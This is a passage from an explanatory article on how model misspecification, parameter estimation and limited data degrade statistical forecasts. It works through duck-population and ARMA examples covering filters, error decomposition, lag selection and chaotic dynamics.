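# How Model Misspecification Degrades Forecasts: Limited Data, Unknown Parameters and Unknown Noise

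## What forecasters know, and what misspecification means

Model misspecification is a mismatch between what a forecaster assumes and the process that generates the data. Almost every forecast involves some misspecification, because people predict weather, prices, traffic and animal populations with simplified equations and short records. A misspecified model can still forecast well. How much accuracy it loses depends on which assumption is wrong, how much data the forecaster has, and how far ahead they are predicting.

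Forecasters also start from different kinds of knowledge. Bornn, Anghel and Steinwart (2018), in *Forecasting with Historical Data or Process Knowledge under Misspecification*, contrast a city engineer, who may have years of traffic records but no model of traffic flow, with a nuclear scientist, who cannot test weapons and has to predict the life of a stockpile from physics. The engineer uses a data-based method, which learns how past values relate to future ones from records alone. The scientist uses a knowledge-based method, which starts from equations for the process and uses data to estimate the system's current state and, if needed, the equations' parameters. In theory, perfect equations give the best possible forecasts, and so does an endless record of a system that never changes. Real forecasters have neither, so it is much less clear which method they should prefer.

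### The hidden state and its measurements

Statisticians describe both situations with a state-space model. It has one equation for the system and one for the measurements:

z(t) = f(z(t−1), θ) + process noise

x(t) = h(z(t)) + observation noise

The state z(t) is the system's true condition at time t, which nobody sees directly. The function f turns one state into the next, and its parameters θ are numbers such as a growth rate. The function h turns the state into the measured value x(t).

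*A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (Auger-Méthé, Newman and colleagues, 2020) discusses models for annual aerial counts of North American ducks, where z(t) is the true number of ducks in year t and x(t) is the count. Process noise is the random part of births and deaths, and observation noise is the error in the count. A hard winter that kills a tenth of the birds leaves fewer to breed in spring, so its effect carries over into later years, whereas a miscount doesn't affect the number of ducks.

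One of the duck models is the stochastic logistic model, with this equation for the state:

z(t) = z(t−1) × exp(β0 + β1 z(t−1) + ε(t))

β0 sets the growth rate when ducks are scarce, and β1, which is negative, lowers that rate as they become crowded. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the noise ε(t), which acts on the growth rate, into the added noise of the general form. With the population in thousands and the invented values β0 = 0.5 and β1 = −0.005, the population levels off at 100. A population of 60 typically grows to 60 × exp(0.5 − 0.3), or about 73.3.

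Any part of this set-up can be unknown. A forecaster may have the wrong form for f, or the right form but not θ, may not know the size or shape of either noise, and almost never knows the current state exactly. Even h can be uncertain, for instance if an aerial survey misses an unknown fraction of the birds. The Apollo missions were a relatively easy case because engineers knew the spacecraft's planned course. They used an algorithm called the Kalman filter to correct its path from inaccurate measurements of its position. Auger-Méthé and colleagues point out that an ecologist rarely knows in advance how fast or in what direction an animal means to travel, and so has to estimate the parameters as well as the state.

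The two equations also rest on the assumptions that the next state depends only on the present one and that the error in one measurement is independent of the error in the next. A survey crew that undercounts several years in a row violates the second assumption.

### Forecasting from equations

A filter combines the equations with measurements as they arrive. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) says that it alternates between two steps. The filter first runs the model forward from its latest estimate of the state. It then compares this prediction with the new measurement and corrects the estimate.

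Suppose last year's estimate was 60 thousand ducks. The logistic model predicts 73.3 for this year, and the survey counts 85, a gap of 11.7. If the filter closes a third of the gap, the new estimate is 77.2, from which the model predicts 86.5 for next year. The fraction depends on how noisy the forecaster assumes the process and the counts are. A wrong assumption about noise can therefore distort the estimated state even when f and θ are right. Once the counts stop, the forecaster applies f repeatedly, with no new counts to correct the predictions.

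Most filters compute a probability distribution for the state rather than a single estimate. The Kalman filter computes this distribution exactly when f and h are linear and both noises are Gaussian (bell-shaped). Other systems need approximations. The unscented Kalman filter passes a few carefully chosen points through f. A particle filter passes many random samples through f and gives more weight to those that better match the latest measurement. Bornn and colleagues use both.

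### Forecasting from records

Analog forecasting, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz introduced in 1969, finds the moment in the historical record that most resembles the present and predicts whatever followed it. A tiny change in the present can switch the closest match to a different moment, which makes the forecast jump. Kernel regression removes the jump by averaging what followed many past situations, with more weight on those that resemble the present. A common weight is exp(−d²/ℓ), where d is the distance between the past situation and the present one and ℓ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The forecaster then rescales the weights so that they add to one. Zhao and Giannakis (2014), in *Analog Forecasting with Dynamics-Adapted Kernels*, tested more elaborate versions of this idea on a simple model of the atmosphere and on the North Pacific in a climate model, and found them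 significantly more skilful than single analogs.

For example, a record might cover three past years in which the duck population was 58, 65 and 95 thousand, and a year later 70, 78 and 97 thousand. If the population is now 60 thousand and ℓ is 50, the weights before rescaling are 0.92, 0.61 and almost zero, and the forecast is 73.2 thousand. This is close to the logistic model's 73.3, although the method uses no equation for the duck population. From a population of 20 thousand, however, the same method forecasts 70 because 58 is the nearest case on record, while the logistic process would typically reach 29.8. Zhao and Giannakis state the general rule that methods without a fixed form need plentiful samples of the situations a system can be in, whereas a partial sample may be enough to estimate the parameters of an explicit model.

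A single measurement often fails to identify the situation. Similar maps of sea surface temperature can come from very different states of the ocean and atmosphere, so forecasters often match a run of recent values. A data-based forecaster then learns from historical data and compares the observations just before the forecast with that history. The filter has only these recent observations, which Bornn and colleagues call the "training set", a phrase that elsewhere usually means the historical data. Their data-based method, a support vector machine, is related to kernel regression. It measures resemblance with the same kind of bell-shaped function but fits the weights to the historical data, with a penalty that favours smooth functions.

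Autoregressions also learn from records, but they fix the form of the link in advance. They predict a series from a weighted sum of its own past values, as in this one-line example:

x(t) = 0.5 x(t−1) + noise

If x is the distance from a long-run average and each forecast is 0.5 times the previous value, a value of 8 today gives forecasts of 4, 2 and 1 for the next three steps. The forecaster only has to estimate the number 0.5, which takes far less data than kernel regression.

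The distinction between the two kinds of forecaster is not sharp. The Gompertz model, an alternative to the logistic model in ecology, assumes that growth depends on the logarithm of the population. When the population is expressed as a logarithm, the model is an autoregression with a constant added. Auger-Méthé and colleagues suspect this statistical convenience helped make the model popular, and caution that its assumption may not always be adequate. An ecologist who uses it for a population with logistic growth has a misspecified model.

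### The narrow and the broad meaning of misspecification

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of θ. The model is misspecified if the true distribution p* lies outside the family, so that no θ satisfies p*(x) = p(x | θ). *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) and *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) both use this definition. It covers the noise as well as f, so a model with the right f is still misspecified if it allows only Gaussian errors while real counts contain occasional huge mistakes. A model is not misspecified just because the forecaster has yet to find the right θ, as long as the family contains the true distribution.

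When a model is misspecified, none of its parameter values is the true one, but under suitable conditions the estimates still converge as data accumulate. They approach the θ that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log p*(x) − log p(x | θ) over data from the true process. Statisticians call this best-fitting value pseudo-true. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes it as the actual target of the fitting, and warns of the danger when the scientist wanted a different quantity. For example, a growth rate estimated from the wrong equation need not be the growth rate of the ducks. Kelly and colleagues add that outliers can shift the pseudo-true value a long way, so even the best fit in this sense may not be one that anybody wants.

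Bornn and colleagues use "misspecification" much more broadly, to cover everything that leaves knowledge of the system incomplete. This includes approximate equations, wrong parameter values, parameters the forecaster still has to learn, and a shortage of data. They acknowledge that others might call some of this "underspecification". The broad sense suits their comparison because the knowledge-based forecaster may lack correct equations and the data-based one may have too little past data.

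| The forecaster's problem | Misspecified in the narrow sense? | In the broad sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form of f | Yes | Yes |
| Right form, parameters fixed at wrong values | Yes | Yes |
| Right form, parameters still to estimate | No | Yes |
| Noise of the wrong shape, or fixed at the wrong size | Yes | Yes |
| Too little historical data | No | Yes |
| Too few recent observations to locate the state | No | Yes |

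The broad sense of "misspecification" groups problems that need different solutions. More data helps when the record is short or the parameters are unknown, but it does not correct a wrong equation. The term is therefore clearer when it refers only to a mismatch between assumption and process, and not to scarce data or unknown parameters.

Even in the narrow sense, nearly every model used in practice is misspecified. Elliott and Timmermann (2016), in *Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, argue that forecasters should regard all their models as misspecified, because any model simple enough to estimate greatly simplifies the real process. If they are right, it is more useful to ask how large the resulting error is and under what conditions it appears than to ask whether a model is misspecified.

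### Four causes of error in one duck forecast

A forecast can miss even when the model is right. *How poorly does my forecast perform under a wrong ARIMA model?*, by González Sopeña, Dasgupta and colleagues, starts from the statistician Chris Chatfield's list of three sources of uncertainty: the model's structure, its parameter estimates, and the data even when structure and parameters are known. A fourth source is that the process itself may change. The duck example can illustrate all four. The table gives the typical population one year ahead, in thousands, if the true process is the logistic model above.

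| Population now | True process | Forecast from the wrong form | Forecast from the right form with poor estimates | True process after loss of habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.8 | 44.7 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| 60 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 68.0 |
| 90 | 94.6 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 84.5 |

Even a forecaster who has the true equation faces unavoidable noise. If ε(t) has a standard deviation of 0.1, a population of 90 will be between 85.6 and 104.6 the next year about two-thirds of the time, and no method can narrow that range. A forecast of next year's count, rather than its population, must also include the observation noise.

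The wrong form is a Gompertz model that agrees with the true process near 100 thousand. It forecasts the next population as ten times the square root of the present one, with both in thousands. Its forecast is almost perfect at 90 thousand but 50% too high at 20 thousand. This is structural error, which remains however long the record grows. A record in which the population always stayed near 100 thousand would show almost no sign of it.

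Poor parameter estimates are a separate problem from misspecification. The fourth column uses the right equation with β0 = 0.6 and β1 = −0.006, values that might well be estimated from a short run of noisy counts. This error shrinks as the record lengthens, but according to Elliott and Timmermann, it can be large enough that a simpler, misspecified model forecasts better than the true model with estimated parameters.

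In the last column, the wetlands have shrunk and the population levels off at 80 thousand. A forecaster who had learned the old process perfectly would predict 94.6 thousand from a population of 90 thousand, about ten thousand too many, and more data from before the change would not help. Whether something counts as a change depends partly on the model. Auger-Méthé and colleagues describe how to add each year's number of ponds as an input to a duck model, so that the equation can stay the same while the number of ponds varies.

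Similar terms can hide these distinctions. *The ecological forecast limit revisited* (2024) uses "process error" for the model's structural error in moving from one state to the next, while Auger-Méthé and colleagues use "process variation" for real randomness in births and deaths. Telling the two apart takes many forecasts, because either can cause a single miss. The Gompertz model overshoots on average whenever the population is at 20 thousand, while noise alone pushes the outcome up about as often as down.

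### Horizon, error size and chaos

The horizon, written h, is the number of steps ahead being forecast. It is unrelated to the measurement function h(z). With annual counts, h = 5 means five years ahead. *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting* (2025) divides the error at a given horizon into three parts: the error in the starting state as the model carries it forward, the random disturbances that accumulate along the way, and the effect of parameter errors, which stay the same at every step. A wrong form of f would add a fourth part.

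The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so errors of 2, −2 and 10 give an RMSE of 6, although their average size is 4.7. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes given the data. Elliott and Timmermann complain that most empirical studies in economics adopt squared error without asking whether it suits the decision at hand. For example, a manager who sets hunting quotas may have more to fear from an overestimate than from an underestimate.

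A chaotic system is a deterministic system in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal variation. An error of 0.001 that doubles at every step passes 1 after ten steps, and making the starting measurement ten times as precise delays this by only three or four steps. The growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent λ, which is positive in a chaotic system, and a small initial error grows roughly in proportion to e^(λh). This growth also affects data-based forecasters. Bach and colleagues show that in analog forecasting, the closest past situation differs slightly from the present one, and the difference grows at the same rate. Chaos also magnifies the small errors that a wrong f or θ introduces at each step.

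RMSE measures only the error of the point forecast, the single predicted number. Many forecasts also include an estimate of their uncertainty, which can be wrong even when the point forecast is accurate. Suppose two ecologists issue identical duck forecasts that typically miss by 10 thousand, but one gives a standard deviation of 10 thousand and the other gives 3 thousand. Their RMSE is the same, but the second ecologist is badly overconfident. Bach and colleagues describe the spread–error ratio, which is the average stated variance divided by the average squared error. The ratio is 1 for the first ecologist and 0.09 for the second. A ratio of 1 does not imply an accurate forecast. An exact filter with a correct model has a ratio of 1 on average, but so does a forecaster who ignores all recent counts and always gives the long-run mean and variance.

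In simulations summarised by Auger-Méthé and colleagues, the ecologists Lindén and Knape used models simpler than state-space models to estimate the effect of the environment on a population. Their 95% confidence intervals missed the true value up to 30% of the time instead of 5%. Those intervals were for a parameter, but intervals around a forecast can fail in the same way. Conversely, a forecaster who uses the Gompertz model at 20 thousand ducks has a central forecast that is 15 thousand too high, but by assuming enough process noise can still have intervals that nearly always contain the outcome.

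## Forecast error from a wrong model and from too little data

Statisticians split the mean squared error of a forecast into parts to compare structural error, which no amount of data removes, with the error from estimating parameters. In *Forecasting with Misspecified Models*, Davies and Newbold (1980) derived how much squared error a forecaster adds by fitting an incorrect model to a single time series. González Sopeña and colleagues later extended Davies and Newbold's result into a full decomposition. Forecasters can use this decomposition to calculate when leaving out part of the true process will improve a forecast.

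### Splitting the mean squared error

Suppose a forecaster uses n past values of a series to predict the next value, y. The split compares three forecasts of y:

- A is the forecast issued in practice, from a wrong model whose coefficients the forecaster has estimated from the n values.
- B is the forecast from the same wrong model with its best-fitting coefficients, which the estimates would approach with unlimited data.
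- C is the forecast from the true model with its true coefficients.

The error of the issued forecast is the sum of three gaps:

A − y = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − y)

The gap A − B comes from estimation, B − C from the wrong form, and C − y from noise that has yet to occur. Squaring both sides and averaging over many possible series gives:

mean of (A − y)² = mean of (A − B)² + mean of (B − C)² + mean of (C − y)² + 2 × mean of (A − B)(B − C)

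The first three terms on the right are the estimation error, the structural error and the unavoidable noise. The last is a cross term that comes from the product of A − B and B − C, which need not average to zero because both gaps depend on the same past values. Squaring the sum of the three gaps also produces two products that involve C − y, but these average to zero. C − y consists only of future noise, which is independent of the past, and A, B and C depend only on the past.

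If the model has the right form, B equals C, so the structural error and the cross term are both zero. If the form is wrong, the gap between A and B closes as the sample grows and the cross term shrinks with it, leaving only the noise and the structural error.

The cross term can be negative. When the latest values follow a pattern that the wrong model fits poorly, they also pull the estimated coefficients towards a better fit to that pattern, so the estimation error offsets some of the structural error. Davies (1977), in the doctoral thesis *Model Misspecification in Time Series Analysis*, avoids the term by assuming that the data used for estimation are independent of the values from which the forecast starts. González Sopeña and colleagues keep the term, which suits a forecaster who has only one series.

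Davies and Newbold also found a formula for the structural error in ARMA models, which combine an autoregression with a moving average. A moving average is a weighted sum of recent shocks, the random disturbances that enter at each step. An ARMA(p, q) model uses p past values and q past shocks. It reduces to an autoregression, AR(p), when q = 0 and to a moving average, MA(q), when p = 0. Any forecast from these models is a weighted sum of past shocks. The structural error is the noise variance times the sum of the squared differences between the weights in the wrong forecast and those in the ideal one.

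For example, take this MA(1) process, with shocks e(t) of variance 1:

y(t) = e(t) − 0.8 e(t−1)

The ideal forecast of the next value is −0.8 e(t). An AR(1) model fitted to unlimited data has a coefficient of −0.488, so its forecast is −0.488 y(t), which equals −0.488 e(t) + 0.390 e(t−1). These weights differ from the ideal ones by 0.312 and 0.390. The squares of these differences add up to 0.25, so using the wrong model raises the mean squared error by 25%.

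All of this requires comparison with a true model, which nobody has for real data. Chatfield objects that no true model exists. Davies answers that some simple model usually approximates reality well enough for practical purposes. One can treat that model as the truth and study what happens when a forecaster fails to find it.

### The best-fitting parameters of a wrong model

González Sopeña and colleagues define the best-fitting parameters of a wrong model as those with the smallest mean squared error one step ahead, on data from the true process. If the model assumes Gaussian noise, these are also the pseudo-true values, which minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only the −log p(x | θ) term of that divergence depends on θ, and for a Gaussian model with a given noise variance s², this term is a constant plus the squared forecast error divided by 2s². Minimising the average squared error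 therefore also minimises the divergence. The two definitions can give different parameters if the model assumes another noise distribution.

González Sopeña and colleagues find these values in practice by simulating a very long series from the true process and fitting the wrong model to it. When the true process is an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 and the fitted model is an MA(1), the exact value is 0.428, and a simulated series of 100,000 values gives 0.429.

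A process with two lags shows what happens to the coefficients that remain when a forecaster leaves one out. Suppose the truth is

y(t) = 0.5 y(t−1) + 0.3 y(t−2) + noise of variance 1

and the forecaster fits only one lag:

y(t) = c y(t−1) + noise

The best value of c is larger than 0.5 because y(t−1) also carries information about the missing y(t−2). In this kind of series, the same coefficient gives the best guess of both the next value and the previous one, so the best guess of y(t−2) is c y(t−1). Substituting this into the true equation gives c = 0.5 + 0.3c, so c = 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714. This is the right coefficient for a one-lag forecast, but an ecologist who read it as the direct effect of last year on this year would overstate that effect by more than 40%.

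The structural error follows from the same substitution. The ideal forecast minus the one-lag forecast is

0.5 y(t−1) + 0.3 y(t−2) − 0.714 y(t−1) = 0.3 × [y(t−2) − 0.714 y(t−1)]

The bracketed term is the error in predicting y(t−2) from y(t−1). Predicting backwards has the same mean squared error as predicting forwards, so the term's mean square equals E, the one-lag model's own mean squared error. Therefore E = 1 + 0.3² × E, which gives E = 1/0.91, or 1.099. The wrong form raises mean squared error by about 10%, and RMSE by about 5%, even with unlimited data.

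The penalty for ignoring a second lag with a coefficient of 0.3 is modest here, but it depends on the substitute coefficient. A forecaster who used the true first coefficient, 0.5, without the second lag would have a mean squared error of 1 + 0.09 × 2.24, or 1.20, where 2.24 is the variance of the series. When a model leaves something out, the true coefficient can forecast worse than the best-fitting one. The value 0.714 is best only for forecasts one step ahead, and forecasts two steps ahead need a different coefficient.

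### When leaving out a lag pays

Against the structural error stands the cost of estimating one more coefficient. In an ordinary regression, the variance of an estimated coefficient is roughly σ²/(n × v), where σ² is the noise variance and v is the variance of the predictor. The forecast multiplies the coefficient's error by the current value of the predictor, whose average square is v. The two v's cancel, so each coefficient adds about σ²/n to the mean squared error, whatever its size. Elliott and Timmermann derive the general result for k coefficients:

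mean squared forecast error ≈ σ² (1 + k/n)

The average squared error on the data used for fitting is lower, at σ² (1 − k/n). With k = 10 coefficients, n = 50 observations and noise of variance σ² = 1, the error is 0.8 on the fitting data and 1.2 on forecasts. Each useless coefficient lowers the error on the fitting data by σ²/n and raises the forecast error by the same amount.

In the two-lag example, the correct model has an error of about 1 + 2/n, and the one-lag model has an error of about 1.099 + 1.1/n. The one-lag model's estimation error is about 2/n, because omitting a lag makes its single coefficient harder to estimate, but the cross term of about −0.9/n offsets nearly half of that. The table compares the two models on this process and on a second one, in which the omitted lag has a coefficient of 0.1 instead of 0.3.

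| Observations | Correct two-lag model | One-lag model, missing lag 0.3 | One-lag model, missing lag 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.200 | 1.209 | 1.111 |
| 50 | 1.040 | 1.121 | 1.030 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.110 | 1.020 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.100 | 1.011 |

Omitting the lag with a coefficient of 0.3 reduces forecast error only when there are fewer than about 10 observations; for the lag with a coefficient of 0.1, the threshold is about 100. These are large-sample approximations, so the figures for 10 observations are rough.

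Omitting a lag with a coefficient of size b adds about b² to the mean squared forecast error, and estimating it from n observations adds about 1/n. The two are equal near b = 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 observations and 0.05 for 400. This threshold is also roughly the standard error of the estimated coefficient. A forecaster does better to drop a lag whose true coefficient is smaller than that standard error, but it is then hard to tell from the data whether the true coefficient is below the threshold.

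With 50 observations, needlessly keeping the lag with a coefficient of 0.1 raises the error by only 0.01, while wrongly dropping the lag with a coefficient of 0.3 raises it by 0.08. Keeping one doubtful coefficient therefore adds little error and guards against a larger one, but keeping twenty would add about 40% to the squared error.

The 1/n rule also assumes that the predictors will behave as they did in the sample. If a predictor moves to four times its usual distance from its mean, the error in its coefficient adds sixteen times as much to the squared forecast error. *Selecting a Model for Forecasting* examines such breaks by simulation. When relevant predictors shifted, loose variable selection gave better forecasts, because the irrelevant variables it let in added little error compared with missing the break. When only irrelevant predictors shifted, each one in the model made forecasts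 much worse, and a plain autoregression was almost always the better choice. In chaotic systems, parameters are harder to estimate from noisy data, and the 1/n rule does not show how much the estimation error will degrade forecasts.

### Simulations in which the wrong model wins

Simulations can check whether the trade-off calculated above also appears with realistic estimation methods. In *Searching for the DGP when forecasting*, Andersson (2006) used them to test whether it is always worthwhile to look for the data-generating process (DGP) when samples are small. A model with few parameters frequently forecast better than one that matched the true process but had estimated parameters. Exponential smoothing, which moves the previous forecast part of the way towards the latest observation, did remarkably well for some processes, especially over short horizons. Andersson also concluded from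 a series of volatility in the French CAC 40 share index that the search is not always worthwhile.

Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, mapped where this happens. They simulated ARMA(1,1) processes over a grid of coefficients, with 1,000 series for each combination. They fitted an AR(1), an MA(1) and the correct ARMA(1,1) to each series of 50 or 100 values, then compared the models' squared errors in forecasting the next value. The AR(1) had the smallest errors over a sizable part of the grid, nicknamed "Greenland", which included many processes with a moving-average term that the AR(1) omits. This area was smaller with 100 values than with 50, as the break-even rule predicts. The MA(1) had the smallest errors over no similarly large area, so having few parameters was not enough on its own.

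One experiment by González Sopeña and colleagues shows the limits of the advantage. They simulated 5,000 series of 100 values from an ARMA(1,1) process with an autoregressive coefficient of 0.8 and a moving-average coefficient of −0.3. The table shows how much the mean squared error of one-step-ahead forecasts exceeded the unavoidable noise.

| Fitted model | From estimation | From the wrong form |
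|---|---|---|
| ARMA(1,1), correct | 1.74% | 0 |
| AR(1) | 1.07% | 3.06% |
| MA(1) | 1.03% | 25.38% |

Estimating one coefficient fewer lowers the AR(1)'s forecast error by two-thirds of a percentage point, but its wrong form raises the error by three points. If the reduction grows in proportion to 1/n, it would outweigh the increase only in a series of about 20 values or fewer. With 1,000 values, the estimation error almost vanished for all three models, but the structural error barely changed.

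Elliott and Timmermann studied the same trade-off in regressions with ten potential predictors and 100 observations. Three predictors mattered in one version and six in the other. A regression on all ten includes every relevant predictor in both cases, but estimating ten coefficients raises squared error by about 10%. Choosing a smaller model from the data gave lower error than the full regression at every predictor strength when three predictors mattered, but only at some strengths when six did.

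Elliott and Timmermann also averaged the forecasts from every possible regression with three of the ten predictors. When six predictors matter, all of these regressions are misspecified. The average was still among the best methods when the predictors were weak, because it shrinks the estimated effects towards zero, which reduces the damage from estimation error. As the true effects grew, this shrinkage biased the forecasts and the advantage disappeared.

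Forecasters usually have to choose among wrong models. In a second experiment, Costantini and Kunst generated data mostly from ARMA(2,2) processes and compared forecasts from an AR(2) and an ARMA(1,1), each with two coefficients. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 observations, the AR(2) had a mean squared error of 1.32 on one process, while the ARMA(1,1) had 2.65. On another process, the errors were nearly equal, at 1.18 and 1.17. The AR(2) did better on most of the processes. Doubling the series to 200 observations improved both models' forecasts but hardly changed the ratio between their errors.

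### Long autoregressions as a default

A forecaster who cannot identify the true process could fit a model flexible enough to approximate almost any process. González Sopeña and colleagues trace this proposal to the statistician Maurice Kendall, who argued in 1971 that fitting a moderately long autoregression takes less time and effort than finding the right ARMA model. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins, who had developed the standard procedure for finding the right model, replied in 1973 that estimating so many coefficients makes the forecasts noisy.

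Kendall's proposal has a mathematical basis, because any ARMA process whose past shocks can be recovered from its past values is also an autoregression with infinitely many lags. For the MA(1) process with coefficient −0.8, the weights on past values begin −0.8, −0.64, −0.51, −0.41. An autoregression with enough lags can approximate the process as closely as desired. Davies calculated how much forecast error this approach adds when the weights have to be estimated from 50 observations. The table compares his results with the structural error of the same process. It also gives figures for 500 observations, which follow from his formula because its estimation term is proportional to 1/n. All figures are percentage increases over the unavoidable one-step-ahead error.

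| Lags fitted | Structural error alone | Total, 50 observations | Total, 500 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 12.7 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 13.8 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 2.3 |

With 50 observations, four or five lags work best, but the forecast is still nearly 13% worse than the ideal. Fitting the correct MA(1) model, which has a single coefficient, would reduce that gap to about 2%. With 500 observations, eight lags come within 2.3% of the ideal, and the exact number of lags matters much less.

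Davies and Newbold concluded that, at sample sizes common in practice, high-order autoregressions can give "grossly sub-optimal" forecasts. This can happen when the influence of old values dies out slowly, as it does when a moving-average coefficient is close to 1 in size. In an extreme case from Davies's thesis, each value is the latest shock minus the shock two steps earlier. With 50 observations and up to ten lags, the smallest loss he could foresee was around 40%. An analyst can accidentally create such a process by unnecessarily converting a series into step-to-step changes.

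Away from that boundary, Kendall's advice works much better. Davies found that, with the best-fitting weights known, four lags lost no more than 5% on any ARMA(1,1) process in his grid with a moving-average coefficient of ±0.75. For the ARMA(2,1) processes he tried, the worst loss with four lags was a little over 12%, and estimating the weights from 50 observations raised this to just under 21%. González Sopeña and colleagues similarly found that four lags removed nearly all of the structural error for their own ARMA(1,1) process, and that each further lag added estimation error for almost no gain.

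A long autoregression is therefore a safe default when the series is long relative to the number of lags and the weights on old values fade quickly. With 100 observations, each unneeded lag adds about 1% to the forecast error, which is small compared with the error from a badly wrong short model. In a simulation based on models of traffic flow, González Sopeña and colleagues likewise found that an unnecessary seasonal term did little harm.

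### Choosing a model from a short series

Forecasters normally choose a model with the same data they use to estimate it, and short series often lead them to the wrong one. González Sopeña and colleagues cite an order-selection method that Pukkila and colleagues proposed in 1990. It performed well with 100 or more observations when p + q was at most 3. With 50 observations, however, it identified one ARMA(1,2) process only 34% of the time and otherwise selected an AR(1), AR(2), AR(3) or MA(2) model.

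Diagnostic tests do not reliably catch these mistakes. The most common kind, the portmanteau test, checks whether a fitted model's errors are still correlated over time. Davies found that both versions he studied were weak at detecting misspecified models, with only a few exceptions.

Longer series do not always lead to the correct model either. *freerangestats.info's Success rates of automated ARIMA fitting* (2015) applied auto.arima, a widely used automatic model-selection procedure in R, to 5,000 series from an AR(1) process. The procedure selected exactly that model in 29% of series with 20 values, and still in only 41% of those with 10,240. This count is strict, since it treats an AR(1) with an added constant as a failure. Most of the wrong selections in the long series also barely affect forecasts, since an unnecessary coefficient adds about 0.01% to the squared error with 10,240 observations.

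The low success rate reflects the purpose of the selection rule. By default, auto.arima uses a version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model on how closely it fits the data, with a penalty for each coefficient. Costantini and Kunst explain that in large samples, AIC keeps an unnecessary coefficient almost 16% of the time, and more data doesn't lower that rate. But AIC tends to produce good forecasts. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) uses a penalty that grows with the sample size. Given enough data, BIC selects the true model if it is among the candidates, but its forecast errors are slightly larger.

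Another option is to choose the model that has forecast best so far. Costantini and Kunst tested this on their ARMA(1,1) processes. They used an AR(1) and an ARMA(1,1) to predict each value in the second half of a series from the values before it, then forecast the next, unseen value with whichever model had the smaller mean squared error. Many economists accept the more complex model only if its advantage is also statistically significant at the 5% level. The best-known test for this is the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the difference in average error could be due to chance.

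In series of 50 values, the extra test helped when the true model was an AR(1) or close to it, provided that Costantini and Kunst set the threshold correctly by simulation. With 100 values, it helped almost only when the AR(1) was correct. With the usual normal-distribution threshold, the test was so conservative that it often kept the AR(1) despite a large moving-average term. A more recent test by Giacomini and White, designed to account for estimation error, was even more conservative.

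A 5% test keeps the simple model unless the evidence against it is strong, although a forecaster has no reason to treat wrongly choosing the complex model as so much worse than wrongly choosing the simple one. Costantini and Kunst found that AIC and the plain comparison of past forecasts behave like tests at roughly the 20% level, which is closer to what forecasting requires. None of these rules can make up for the information missing from a short series, but Costantini and Kunst mildly prefer AIC because it uses the whole series and takes far less computing than the best of the tests.

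The choice of model may also affect a forecast's stated uncertainty less than its central value. *Model uncertainty and the forecast accuracy of ARMA models*, by Gonçalves Mazzeu, Ruiz and Veiga, compares how uncertainty about the parameters, the number of lags and the shape of the noise affects forecasts of the whole probability distribution. The shape of the noise mattered most in samples of moderate size. Forecasters who disagree about the second lag may still issue almost the same intervals. A forecaster who has the right lags but wrongly assumes Gaussian noise can misjudge how often large errors occur.

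## Learning a model's parameters from noisy data

In the examples so far, estimating a parameter adds a small forecast error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. That rule can fail badly in a chaotic system. A forecaster with the right equations may estimate a growth rate so wrong that the equations describe a steady population instead of a fluctuating one. In 2013, two groups of ecologists disagreed about whether to respond to this problem by forecasting such populations with data-based methods or by fitting the equations differently.

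### Estimating the state and the parameters together

A knowledge-based forecaster usually has to estimate the parameters and the current state from the same noisy record, and each estimate depends on the other.

The logistic map, a simpler relative of the duck model, shows the difficulty:

z(t+1) = r z(t) (1 − z(t))

Here r is the growth rate and z is the population as a fraction of K, the population at which crowding would leave no survivors. When r is between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/r. Above 3 it cycles between high and low values, and chaos begins at about r = 3.57.

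A common method of joint estimation treats r as an extra part of the state that stays the same from year to year. After each count, the filter corrects both the population and r. Suppose the filter's estimate of last year's population is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and its estimate of r is 3.70, with a standard deviation of 0.2. It predicts a population of 0.78 this year, but the count is 0.90. If counts have a standard deviation of 0.13, a Kalman-type correction raises the population estimate to 0.82 and r to 3.74. The filter treats the remaining difference between 0.82 and 0.90 as measurement error.

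If the high count was entirely a measurement error, both corrections are wrong, and they compound each other, lowering the forecast for the following year from 0.64 to 0.55. Over many counts, such mistakes should average out. But the filter's standard deviation for r shrinks with every count, whether or not its estimate is good. Once it has fallen to 0.02, the same gap between count and forecast moves the estimate by only 0.0004, so an estimate that is wrong by then stays close to its wrong value. Forecasters often guard against this by letting r drift slightly at random each year in the model. The estimate then keeps responding to new counts, but it never settles on a single value, even if r is really constant.

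Several combinations of state and parameter may also fit a short record almost equally well. The table shows two populations with different growth rates and starting values.

| Year | r = 3.7 | r = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The two columns differ by 27% in the first year, 20% in the last and less than 10% in between. If counts are typically off by 20%, we can hardly tell from five of them whether a population is chaotic or alternates regularly between two values. More data should make this clear, but a longer record of a chaotic system creates another problem.

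### Why a chaotic model has a jagged likelihood

The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability, or probability density, that the model assigns to the observed data under that value. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value with the highest likelihood. Bayesian estimation multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution, which represents the forecaster's beliefs before seeing the data, to get a posterior distribution over parameter values. Both work well when the likelihood has a single smooth peak near the truth.

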